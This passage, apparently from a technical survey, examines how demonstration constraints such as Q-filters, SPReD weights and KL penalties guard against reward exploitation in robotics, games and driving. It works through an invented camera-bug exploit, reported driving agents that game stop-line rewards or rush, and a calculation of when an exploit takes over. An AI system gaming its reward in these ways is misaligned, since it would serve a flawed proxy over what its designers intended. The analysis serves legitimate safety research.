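The filter did even worse in Liu, Tan and colleagues (2023), *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations*. Their method, TD3fG, clones the demonstrations into a reference policy and penalizes the agent for departing from that policy in any state it visits. The imitation weight falls linearly from 1 to 0 over training, while the weight on the Q-value rises from 0 to 1. They then tried a Q-filter instead, on three simulated walking robots. The last column gives the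 score of TD3, the underlying algorithm, without demonstrations.

| Robot | Linear schedule (TD3fG) | Q-filter | No demonstrations (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,704 | 1,810 | 2,376 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,602 | 1,631 | 5,102 |
| Walker2d | 4,065 | 3,156 | 2,319 |

The filter did worse than the schedule on all three robots, and on two of them it also did worse than using no demonstrations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the critic's early mistakes weaken the guidance and that the filter has no smooth transition from imitation to reward, but they did not test these explanations separately.

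An early critic can sometimes help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses a critic to choose which recorded robot data to train on, over six rounds of training. Bypassing this filter in the first two rounds cut success after the second round from 77.5% to 50% on inserting a rod, and from 100% to 82.5% on stacking. Once the filter was restored, the final difference in success was at most 2.5 percentage points. This method filters training data rather than a cloning loss, so it doesn't directly contradict Liu and colleagues, but it suggests that the damage from a poor early critic depends a lot on the setup.

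Abrupt switching also causes trouble later in training. When the two Q-values are close, small changes in the critic flip the indicator back and forth, switching the pull toward the demonstrator between zero and full strength. Kim, Niekum and Deshpande (2021) report in *SCAPE* that these oscillations kept their policy from converging. Once the agent's success rate reached a threshold (65% on two tasks and 85% on a third), they had it imitate its own past actions instead of the demonstrations. In an ablation on one task, this raised average success and made the runs more consistent. After the switch, however, the loss no longer depends on the demonstrators. If the agent had learned an exploit by then, imitating itself would reinforce it.

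On/off rules don't always reduce performance much. *MARL-GPT* (2026), a model for groups of cooperating agents, tested a rule that reinforces an action only if its estimated advantage is positive. The rule performed nearly as well as the standard loss and was easier to tune.

### Replacing the switch with a confidence weight

A program can scale the cloning loss by the critics' confidence that the demonstrator's action is better, instead of switching the loss on and off. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) does this with ten critics that start from different random values. The critics' estimates disagree where they were trained on little relevant experience, so the method uses the spread of the estimates to measure uncertainty. The method, SPReD, has two versions, both of which multiply the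 cloning loss in each recorded state by a weight p between 0 and 1.

SPReD-P sets p to the estimated probability that the demonstrator's action is better:

p = Φ( A / √(σ_d² + σ²) )

A is the critics' average Q-value for the demonstrator's action minus their average for the agent's. σ_d and σ are the standard deviations of the two sets of estimates, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. p is close to 0.5 when the critics disagree widely and approaches 1 or 0 when they agree, in which case SPReD-P behaves like the Q-filter.

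SPReD-E depends on the size of the advantage:

p = e^(A/β) − 1, limited to between 0 and 1

Here β is ten times the typical spread of the critics' estimates, measured by the interquartile range. The weight is zero whenever the agent's action has the higher average, and it rises toward 1 as the demonstrator's average exceeds the agent's by more relative to the spread.

Zhu and colleagues compared these with the Q-filter on eight simulated tasks, with five runs each. The table shows success rates on four of them after 1 million steps, or 10 million for stacking:

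| Task | Q-filter | Q-filter with 10 critics | SPReD-P | SPReD-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 79.2% | 88.0% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Pick up and place a block | 60.8% | 68.8% | 83.2% | 88.8% |
| Stack 2 blocks | 4.8% | 14.4% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Stack 3 blocks | 4.8% | 4.0% | 24.8% | 38.4% |

RLPD, a recent method that also learns from demonstrations with ten critics, reached 6.4% on stacking two blocks. SPReD-E did not outperform the Q-filter on every task, though. For turning a block in a robot hand, it scored 83.2%, but the Q-filter with ten critics scored 85.6%.

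The Q-filter's 4.8% success rate on two blocks is far below the 99% that Nair and colleagues reported. Zhu and colleagues used a different version of the stacking task and measured success after a fixed number of steps, while Nair and colleagues took the best result from each run. The low figure reflects slow learning more than a limit on what the filter can achieve.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the smooth weight itself. On pick-and-place, SPReD-P with only two critics reached 77.6%, compared with 60.8% for the Q-filter. SPReD-E needs the larger ensemble, since it reached only 15.2% with two critics.

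SPReD also handled bad data better. When 99 of 100 demonstrations were random movements, the Q-filter did worse than an agent with no demonstrations, while both versions of SPReD kept learning. Zhu and colleagues found that in a similar run, most SPReD-P weights started near 0.5, began to split after about a million steps, and ended close to 0.

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses a smooth weight for recordings that contain only states, so the agent has to infer the expert's actions. The method passes the difference between the two Q-values through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, then reduces the result in regions where the critic has had little training and caps it where the inferred action is unreliable.

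When the critics' estimates are uncertain, SPReD-P keeps about half of the cloning loss, while SPReD-E and the method of Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis drop nearly all of it. Either choice may work for fast learning, but dropping the loss is the worse safeguard because it lets the agent depart from the demonstrators where its value estimates are least certain.

### A worked example with a sensor bug

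Suppose the Lego arm holds a brick above another one. At every step, the agent earns a reward proportional to the stack's height, which a camera estimates. A finished stack earns 0.1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.98 and no time limit, this reward has a discounted value of 0.1/0.02 = 5.0, and the critic correctly estimates that value for the person's action, lowering the brick into place. The agent lowers it at a slight angle and sometimes misses, so the critic's estimate for the agent's action is 4.2. The person's action has the higher estimate, so the cloning loss applies and the agent's aim improves.

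The camera has a bug, though. A brick held close to the lens looks like a tall stack and pays 0.15 per step. The agent takes some random actions during training, and a few of them carry the brick up near the lens. No person ever took it there, so the cloning loss has no term for those states, and the agent learns to hold the brick in front of the camera. The critic's targets then pass this value back, one step at a time, to the state where people lowered the brick. Ignoring the few steps it takes to get there, lifting the brick is worth 0.15/0.02 = 7.5. Lowering it is still worth 5.0, assuming the bricks lock together and the arm can't pull them apart again. Since 5.0 is less than 7.5, the cloning loss switches off. (The bug is invented, but an agent called R2D3 did find a sensor bug in a simulated task.)

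A margin of 1 doesn't help, because 5.0 is also less than 6.5. The table shows how much of the pull toward the demonstrator remains under each rule. The SPReD values are for ten critics that agree closely (standard deviation 0.3), and the sigmoid values are for a well-trained critic and a slope of 1.

| Rule | Before the agent finds the bug (5.0 against 4.2) | After (5.0 against 7.5) |
|---|---|---|
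| Q-filter | 1 | 0 |
| Q-filter with a margin of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q-filter with ε = 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| SPReD-P | 0.97 | 0.000000002 |
| SPReD-E | 0.22 | 0 |
| Sigmoid rule | 0.69 | 0.08 |

SPReD-P keeps imitating the demonstration a little longer while the critics' value estimates for the bug still differ. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.3, its imitation weight after the discovery would be 0.19. But the agent keeps repeating a profitable action, so the critics' estimates for it soon converge.

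To keep the cloning loss on, the margin would have to exceed 2.5, a third of the value of the agent's action, and it would then also hold back real improvements of the same size. A small margin would help in one situation, where the bricks did not lock and the agent could lower the brick now and lift it to the lens one step later. The critic would then rate lowering at 0.98 × 7.5 = 7.35 or slightly more. The plain filter would still switch the cloning loss off, but a margin of 1 would keep it on. That margin would also keep the loss on when the agent had found a real improvement that it could postpone by a step.

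Margins and ensembles reduce errors in predicting future proxy reward, but this example has no such error, because holding the brick to the lens really does give 0.15 per step. Zhu and colleagues tested SPReD with faulty rewards, but the faults were random. In one test, each failed step had a 10% chance of giving 0, the reward for success, instead of the usual −1. A failed step then gives −0.9 on average, still worse than success, so more data can recover the right ranking. The camera bug changes the ranking itself, so more data makes the critic more certain of the wrong ranking.

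### The argument, premise by premise

1. The critic learns to predict the proxy reward.
2. In each recorded state, the filter keeps the cloning loss only if the critic rates the demonstrator's action above the agent's.
3. An exploit that is worth pursuing earns more proxy reward than what the demonstrator did.
4. So once the critic has learned what the exploit pays and the agent has adopted it, the filter switches the cloning loss off there.
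5. A cloning loss that is off gives no protection.

Because the filter relies on the reward it might need to guard against, it stops constraining the agent wherever an exploit earns more reward than the demonstration.

Zhu and colleagues prove something close to the fourth step. If the critics' estimates converge to the true values of the best possible policy, the SPReD weight on every demonstrated action that is worse than the best one goes to zero. They reasonably present this as an advantage, since the agent stops copying bad demonstrations without anyone setting a schedule. But "worse" means worse under the reward the agent trains on, so in the Lego example the agent would also stop copying the person who stacked the bricks properly.

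The fourth step is also the weakest point, because the agent has to find the exploit first. Early in training, the cloning loss steers it toward ordinary behavior, so the agent may never try the odd movement that triggers the bug. This protection depends on luck and on how much the agent explores, and it ends once the critic learns how much reward the bug yields.

With a fixed KL penalty, an exploit must increase reward by more than the penalty, which applies for as long as the agent departs from the reference policy. A Q-filter removes the imitation penalty as soon as the exploit's Q-value is slightly higher than the demonstration's.

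Designers could also train the critic on something besides the reward. An earlier method, deep Q-learning from demonstrations, trains the critic to rate the demonstrator's action above all others. A filter based on such a critic would tend to keep imitation on. Nair and colleagues point out that training the critic this way can make it impossible for the agent to outperform the demonstrator.

*QF3* (2026) limits the critic instead of the imitation. Its policy learns to reproduce actions from the replay buffer, and the critic can improve on them only within a small distance. Beyond that distance, the policy is trained only to imitate the recorded action. If the lens trick requires a large departure from the recorded action, this limit would prevent the policy from jumping to it directly. However, the agent's own improved actions keep entering the buffer, so the actions it imitates change,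 and the policy could still reach the trick through a series of small steps that each raise the Q-value.

### When the better action is a real improvement

When the critic rates the agent's action above the demonstrator's, that rating is often correct. In a task where a robot arm slides a puck to a distant target, only 7 of Nair and colleagues' 100 demonstrations succeeded, and an agent that faithfully copied the other 93 would mostly fail.

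In *SCAPE*, Kim and colleagues trained robots to handle fragile objects from 25 unsafe demonstrations, which closed the gripper without regard for breakage. The reward included a penalty for the estimated force. In the block task, agents without the Q-filter kept copying the hard grip and consistently broke the object during training. With the filter and the switch to self-imitation, the agent learned a gentler grip and reached 100% success, which required an intact object. Dropping the constraint made this robot safer, so a demonstration constraint protects only to the extent that the demonstrated behavior is safe.

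In both cases, the filter compares two predictions of reward and drops the demonstration if its predicted reward is lower. It helped with the fragile objects because the designers had included force in the reward. If they had rewarded only the object's position, a gentle grip would have earned no more than a crushing one, and the critic would have had no basis for preferring it. Skalse and colleagues show that leaving terms out of a reward usually doesn't make it harder to exploit.

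The same project ran into a gap of this kind in another task, where a robot slides a chip up a wall to a target. At first the goal specified only the chip's position. The agent kept moving the chip around the target instead of letting it rest, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the way the simulator models friction. Under that reward, a chip moving near the target counted as much as one lying still, so the filter's comparison of Q-values did not favor the still one. Kim and colleagues solved the problem by changing the reward, adding the chip's velocity to the goal.

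## Keeping or lowering a KL penalty in games and driving

A KL penalty is a more plausible safeguard than a Q-filter because it acts in every state the agent visits, not only in states that appear in the demonstrations. Researchers have used KL penalties to train a Minecraft player, a StarCraft II player rated above 99.8% of ranked humans, a Diplomacy player that won a tournament against people, and several simulated drivers. Some lowered the penalty during training, and others kept it to the end.

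Designers keep the penalty in the driving systems that use one, where the agent has to get along with people in traffic, and lower it in Minecraft, where only the score counts. StarCraft doesn't fit this pattern, and Diplomacy fits it only in part.

### Which way the divergence runs

KL divergence is not symmetric. The penalty in the Lego example was KL(π‖π₀), which averages over the agent's actions. The reverse, KL(π₀‖π), averages over the reference policy's actions, as the kickstarting loss does. The table compares the two for a simulated car.

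| People (reference policy) | Agent | KL(π‖π₀) | KL(π₀‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way half the time | Gives way 1% of the time | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| Reverse one time in 1,000 | Reverses 90% of the time | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Reverse one time in 1,000,000 | Reverses 90% of the time | 12.1 | 2.3 |

KL(π₀‖π) is better at preserving ordinary habits such as giving way, but KL(π‖π₀) looks like the better guard against exploits. It gives a much stronger penalty to strategies that people never use, and only its penalty depends much on how rare a strategy is among people.

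Most of the systems below use KL(π₀‖π), usually without a stated reason. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), which adapts a driving policy to new cities through self-play, explains that this order penalizes the agent for abandoning actions that were likely under the original policy but leaves it room to adapt where the new city requires it. *SPACeR* (2025), another driving system, uses KL(π‖π₀) as a signal at every step to pull the agent's choices toward human ones.

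### Minecraft: a penalty that shrinks

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. Its goal was to craft a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes a skilled player more than 20.

To build the reference policy, Baker and colleagues recorded the keypresses of paid players and trained a network to infer keypresses from video. They used the network to label about 70,000 hours of online videos and trained a policy on them by behavior cloning. They then trained the policy further by behavior cloning on a smaller set of videos that show the first minutes of a game. Reinforcement learning started from this policy, with a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe.

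The training loss included ρ · KL(π₀‖π), where ρ is the imitation weight and π₀ is a frozen copy of the clone. The weight started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% per iteration. It was still about 0.027 when the run ended after roughly 4,000 iterations, so the agent never trained on reward alone.

The KL penalty was meant to stop reinforcement learning from erasing skills the agent had learned from the videos but did not yet need. A low weight did not prevent this, and a high one kept the agent from optimizing the reward. Baker and colleagues therefore started with a high weight and let it decay, which they say guarantees that the agent can eventually maximize the reward, however much its behavior has to change. The decay would also leave the agent free to exploit any flaw in the reward.

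| Starting policy | KL penalty | Furthest progress | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Occasional sticks | Almost none |
| Clone of all videos | Yes | Iron ore and furnaces | About 13 |
| Clone of early-game videos | No | Crafting table | Up to about 4 |
| Clone of early-game videos | Yes | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games | About 25 |

The agent without a penalty stalled after 100,000 of 1.4 million games, even though Baker and colleagues tried five learning rates and kept the best. The agent with the penalty crafted an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for human players who had the same goal. The human players crafted a diamond pickaxe more often than the agent, in 12% of games.

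These results show that the agent needs the penalty early on, but not that lowering it helps, because Baker and colleagues published no numbers for a constant weight. They also ran each experiment only once.

The only measurements are of strength, namely the reward and the items obtained. The reward had at least one small gap. It included points for coal and torches because coal is useful as fuel and torches keep enemies away. Together these items were worth 4 of the 24 points available before the first diamond, but the agent rarely burned the coal or placed the torches. Neither the reward nor the count of items obtained depends on whether the agent uses a torch once it has one.

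### StarCraft: a penalty kept for strength

Designers do not always drop the penalty when the score is the goal. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues kept it throughout AlphaStar's reinforcement learning, although they trained the agent only on wins and losses, plus some rewards for following human strategies.

The reference policy was trained on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then on 16,000 games won by very strong players. AlphaStar started as a copy of this policy and was then penalized whenever its action probabilities differed from the policy's. Vinyals and colleagues describe the penalty as the divergence "between the supervised and current policy" and cite work on distillation, so the order of the terms is probably KL(π₀‖π).

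AlphaStar's training kept the KL penalty mainly to help exploration. Suppose the agent has learned to fight well with ground units. Its first attempts with air units will be clumsy and lose games, and random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps that a good air strategy needs. By pulling the agent toward human play, the penalty keeps it using such strategies long enough to get better at them. For the same purpose, AlphaStar sometimes earned extra reward for following a build order (the sequence of a player's first buildings and units) taken from a human game.

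Vinyals and colleagues tested each use of human data in a simpler setting, with one map, one type of match-up and a shorter run. The ratings are Elo scores, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" bot scores 418.

| Human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloning only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the clone, no KL penalty | 1,020 |
| Same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
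| Same, with rewards for human build orders as well | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning improved the clone by only 84 points without the penalty, and the penalty added another 380. In the kickstarting experiments, by contrast, a constant weight left the student close to its teacher's level. With the penalty still on, the full AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, compared with 84% for the clone. Vinyals and colleagues did not report a version with a decaying weight, so these figures don't show whether lowering the weight late in training would have made AlphaStar stronger.

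AlphaStar's reward leaves little room for exploits, since the designers wanted it to win, but its interface leaves more. It can select any set of its units at once, more flexibly than people can, and it can target places outside its camera view more precisely. Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent does not seem to exploit these abilities, "because of the human prior". Designers rarely credit human data with a benefit other than faster learning or stronger play.

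The evidence for it is thin, though. They cite a statement by a professional player who advised the project and is one of the paper's authors. He found that AlphaStar did not feel superhuman, but he was judging the final agent, which also had limits on its speed and camera. A comparison of how often agents with and without the penalty used the extra abilities would have tested the claim directly, and the published ablations report only strength. (AlphaStar also trained against agents called exploiters, but their job was to find weaknesses in its play, not flaws in its reward.)

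### Diplomacy: a human model of the other players

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Everyone moves at the same time, and a player can order a unit to support someone else's attack. Only one player can win, but it is almost impossible to do well without cooperating. In the no-press version players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

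An agent that trains only against copies of itself can learn signals that no person would recognize. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier agent, DORA, that learned without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, where cooperation doesn't matter, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone but itself.

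Their remedy builds on a search method called piKL. On each turn the program looks one move ahead and repeatedly adjusts every player's choices. Each player i maximizes

u − λ · KL(πᵢ‖τᵢ)

where u is the expected score and τ is a policy cloned from human games. After many rounds of adjustment, the probability of a move approaches τ · e^(Q/λ), up to a scaling factor, with Q the move's average expected score.

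If people play one move 1,000 times less often than another, the program will prefer the rare move only if its expected score is higher by more than λ · ln 1,000, or about 6.9λ. With λ = 0.1, the rare move must be better by about 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, which almost never happens. With λ = 0.0001, it must be better by only about 0.0007.

Bakhtin and colleagues' agent, Diplodocus, models each player's λ as equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. After computing how such a group would play, it chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 to make its openings more varied and more human. Diplodocus therefore predicts that the others will play somewhat like people, while its own penalty is close to zero. Bakhtin and colleagues reason that the best partner for people responds well to how they play, which is different from playing the same way.

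Even with a small λ, Diplodocus is somewhat constrained, because its search considers at most 30 likely moves per player. The network that proposes these moves learned from self-play games in which the penalty was active, so it seldom proposes moves that people never make.

They entered four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Every game had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent. The table gives each agent's rank by Elo among the 43 participants who played at least five games. With seven players, an even share of the points would be 14.3%.

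| Agent | Penalty during training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | None for the agent; the others imitate people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, and all three picked one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

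BRBot trained against six clones of human players, with no penalty on its own moves, and finished within the margin of error of Diplodocus. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training against human-like opponents, whether or not the agent itself has to play like a human. In a separate test against a mix of other programs, BRBot scored 18%, while the Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot learned to exploit blunders that clones make and people mostly don't.

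As the guess predicts, the designers kept the human data because human partners matter here, but they used it mostly to model the other players. They cut the penalty on the agent's own choice of move almost to zero.

### Driving: a small, fixed penalty

Driving, like Diplomacy, requires fitting in with other people's habits, and training a car only with copies of itself does not push it toward those habits. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* that self-play does not favor either side of the road. Cars that can predict how their copies react may also drive much closer together than people would accept.

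They started from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and added a penalty to make human-regularized PPO, or HR-PPO:

loss = (1 − λ) · PPO loss + λ · KL(π₀‖π)

The reference policy is cloned from just 30 minutes of human driving, and λ stays at 0.06. The reward is 1 for reaching the destination and 0 otherwise. A car that crashes or leaves the road is removed from the simulation and earns nothing. Cornelisse and Vinitsky deliberately left out rewards for keeping a safe distance or obeying road rules, because they wanted the KL penalty to encourage that behavior instead.

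The researchers tested the agents in 10,000 unfamiliar traffic scenes, first with copies of the same agent controlling every car and then with one agent among cars that replayed recorded human driving.

| Agent | Reached goal, among copies | Collided, among copies | Reached goal, among recordings | Collided, among recordings | Left the road, among recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone only | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
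| PPO, no penalty | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| HR-PPO | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

The penalty makes little difference when the agent drives among copies of itself, but it cuts collisions by almost half among recorded human drivers. A test in the training environment alone would not have shown most of this benefit.

The penalty also passes on faults in the demonstrations. Replaying the recorded human actions in this simulator takes the car off the road in more than 12% of scenes, because the recordings are noisy. HR-PPO corrects most of these errors, but its cars still leave the road more often than those trained with plain PPO, and the off-road rate rises with λ. Cornelisse and Vinitsky say it is unclear whether a KL term can make up for the missing parts of the reward.

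Two years later, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the experiment with 20 billion training steps instead of 140 million. The reward now subtracted 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The penalty was again KL(π₀‖π), with λ fixed at 0.075, and they varied how much human driving data they used to train the reference policy. The table shows how the agents performed among recorded traffic. Success means reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road, and an at-fault collision is one the agent caused.

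| Human driving data | Success | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, the success rate was practically the same as with none. The penalty cut at-fault collisions to a third but about doubled departures from the road. Judged by success rate alone, the penalty would have seemed not worth keeping.

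The agents trained without the penalty also finished sooner, in 38 steps on average compared with 64 for those trained with it. This is a flaw in the objective. Training discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so arriving after 38 steps is worth about 0.68 and arriving after 64 steps about 0.53. An agent that would reach its goal either way therefore gets nearly 30% more reward by rushing. Cornelisse and colleagues call this an undesirable side effect, since human drivers want to arrive on time, not as fast as possible. They describe the human approach as satisficing, which is close to mild optimization.

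Rushing meets the definition of an exploit, though a mild one, and the penalty reduced it here. The agents with the penalty also kept longer following distances, cut in less and gave way at intersections.

When agents with the penalty did crash, the collisions were less severe. Of the collisions they caused, 2.0% involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, compared with 23.3% for agents without it. The published figures don't quite fit together, though, because that many hard impacts would put the average change in speed for agents without the penalty above 2.5 meters per second, and Cornelisse and colleagues report 2.10. The direction of the effect is probably right, but its exact size is less certain.

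The fixed penalty did not limit these agents to their reference policy's performance. The reference policy, cloned from 30 minutes of driving, succeeded in 37% of scenes with recorded traffic, while the agent trained with the penalty succeeded in 96.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues did not test a decaying weight, and these results gave them little reason to.

Recorded people are a limited stand-in for real ones because they can't react to the agent. For example, the agent can't avoid some collisions in which a recorded car hits it from behind. On the 200 hardest scenes, the rate of at-fault collisions rose from 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%. These results also don't show how any of the agents would drive on a real road.

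### Driving without human data

Some groups use no demonstrations and still want cars that can share the road with people. The best-known result is GIGAFLOW, a 2025 system that trained cars, pedestrians and cyclists through self-play alone. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), GIGAFLOW trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometers. Cornelisse and colleagues note that it used nine individually tuned reward terms and randomly varied the simulated world, and they agree that it learned natural and cautious driving.

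GIGAFLOW also varied the weights of its reward terms during training, so the simulated traffic included many driving styles. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* credits this variety with much of its success. Self-play alone did much worse in tests with 100 billion steps of experience. Agents trained among copies of themselves drove worse among cars that followed a simple rule-based model than among those copies, whether the reward covered only goals and crashes or also comfort and lane-keeping.

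Designers can teach human conventions without a demonstration constraint, but the reward then has to describe those conventions, and the agent can exploit any mistake in the description. For example, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) adapted GIGAFLOW's ideas to train cars to drive in Tartu, Estonia. The cars mostly turned from the correct lane and crossed intersections without collisions, but they exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs, and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate.

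This is the clearest report of reward exploitation in any of the driving work, and it comes from a system without a demonstration constraint. The researchers did not train a version with one, so we can't tell whether its absence caused the exploitation. The excessive trust in other cars probably arose because every other car in training was a copy that did cooperate. A KL(π₀‖π) penalty might well have helped with the stop signs, at least if the people in the recordings nearly always braked for them, because this direction of KL penalizes a policy most for dropping common human actions.

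Newer work continues both with and without human data. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together without any human recordings and gives each type of road user its own reward. *SPACeR* keeps the human reference but uses a much larger one, a model trained on 500,000 recorded scenes.

### When designers keep the penalty

The weights in the table cannot be compared across rows, because the rewards and losses they balance are on different scales.

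| System | Reference policy | Order | Weight | Measured without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft (Baker and colleagues) | Clone of online videos | KL(π₀‖π) | 0.2, falling to about 0.027 | Reward and items |
| AlphaStar (Vinyals and colleagues) | Clone of 971,000 games | Probably KL(π₀‖π) | Kept throughout | Elo |
| Diplodocus (Bakhtin and colleagues) | Clone of human games | KL(π‖π₀) | 0.0001 to 0.1 for all players; 0.0001 for its own move | Score, prediction of human moves |
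| HR-PPO (Cornelisse and Vinitsky) | Clone of 30 minutes of driving | KL(π₀‖π) | 0.06, fixed | Goals, crashes, similarity to people |
| Larger driving study (Cornelisse and colleagues) | Clones of 10 minutes to 30 hours | KL(π₀‖π) | 0.075, fixed | The same, plus speed and severity of crashes |
| GIGAFLOW | None | None | None | No version with a penalty |

The two driving studies kept the penalty because people share the road, and Baker and colleagues lowered it in a game where the agent plays alone. Both choices fit the guess that the penalty is worth keeping when an agent must fit in with people. AlphaStar is the main exception because it kept the penalty in a game that doesn't require this. Its designers did want it to hold up against strategies human opponents were likely to use, though, so human behavior mattered somewhat. GIGAFLOW is the opposite exception, since its cars need human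 conventions but it never had a penalty.

Bakhtin and colleagues also note that earlier work, including AlphaStar, typically used KL penalties to speed up learning and help exploration, whereas their own goal was to model and coordinate with people.

More of the cases fit a simpler rule, that designers keep the penalty as long as the results they look at get worse without it. The driving researchers tested their agents among recorded people, so they saw collisions that did not show up in self-play. AlphaStar lost Elo without the penalty, so its designers kept it. In Minecraft, only the reward mattered, and a high penalty weight reduced it. Under this rule, an exploit that raised the result would seem to justify lowering the weight.

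Even the experiments without a penalty provide little evidence about removing one, because most of them never had one. The driving agents without a penalty started from random networks. Three other agents started as clones of people but had no constraint from the first step of reinforcement learning: the Minecraft agent that stalled, the AlphaStar variant with 1,020 Elo, and DNVI, a Diplomacy agent that is otherwise like DORA.

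DNVI is the only one of these agents whose researchers tracked whether it still played like a person. Bakhtin and colleagues found that its moves diverged from human play as training went on. In games with other programs it scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the Diplodocus agents. A similar agent scored 20% when they limited the divergence from human play by not using the updated move-proposal network in self-play.

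A human grip on a hammer earns reward by itself, which may be why the hand trained with DAPG kept it. In Diplomacy, a convention is useful only if the other players share it. Once every player is a copy of the agent, human conventions earn no more reward than any others, so the reward doesn't favor keeping them.

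## How much protection a given constraint strength provides

The games and driving systems used imitation weights from 0.0001 to 0.2, but the weight alone is not enough to determine how likely an exploit is. For a single isolated choice, a short calculation gives the exact probability from the weight, how rare the exploit is under the reference policy, and how much extra proxy reward it earns.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

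Suppose the agent takes one action a and receives proxy reward r(a). It picks its probabilities π to maximize

Σ π(a) · r(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · log [π(a) / π₀(a)]

where π₀ is the reference policy. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must leave the total unchanged. That happens only if r(a) − λ · log [π(a) / π₀(a)] has the same value for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

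π(a) = π₀(a) · e^(r(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short proof. Statisticians call this exponential tilting, and the Diplomacy search method piKL settles on the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief about how to act and the reward as evidence that updates it. A small λ makes the evidence count for more.

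Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another cancels Z, so the odds between two actions are their odds under the reference policy multiplied by e^(reward gap/λ). Halving λ squares this multiplier. With a reward gap of 4, the multiplier is 7.4 at λ = 2, 55 at λ = 1 and 2,981 at λ = 0.5. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this ratio to explain reward hacking: when the proxy ranks a worse output above a better one, the penalized optimum shifts probability toward the worse one.

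### A worked example

Suppose a robot arm can act in three ways. The ordinary way has a reference probability of 0.899 and earns a proxy reward and a true reward of 1 each. A skilled way, which people manage one time in ten, has a reference probability of 0.1 and earns 2 on both. An exploit has a reference probability of 0.001 and earns a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of −1.

| λ | Ordinary | Skilled | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
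|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 15.4% | 0.7% | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| 1.5 | 81.1% | 17.6% | 1.3% | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| 1.3 | 79.1% | 19.0% | 1.9% | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 73.4% | 22.2% | 4.5% | 1.40 | 1.13 |
| 0.75 | 60.5% | 25.5% | 13.9% | 1.81 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 16.0% | 64.5% | 3.74 | −0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 99.9% | 5.00 | −1.00 |

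As λ falls, true reward is close to its peak at 1.5, peaks at about 1.3, and then collapses. Proxy reward keeps rising throughout, so an engineer who watches only the proxy has no reason to stop lowering λ. The collapse would also happen quickly under a schedule like DAPG's, which halves the weight every 13.5 iterations and would take λ from 1 to 0.5 in 14 iterations.

Even the best weight raises true reward only from 1.10 to 1.15. The skilled action's probability never exceeds 26%, because any λ low enough to strongly favor that action favors the exploit even more. Without the exploit, λ = 0.25 would give the skilled action a probability of 86% and raise true reward to 1.86. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same problem for agents with a mediocre reference policy.

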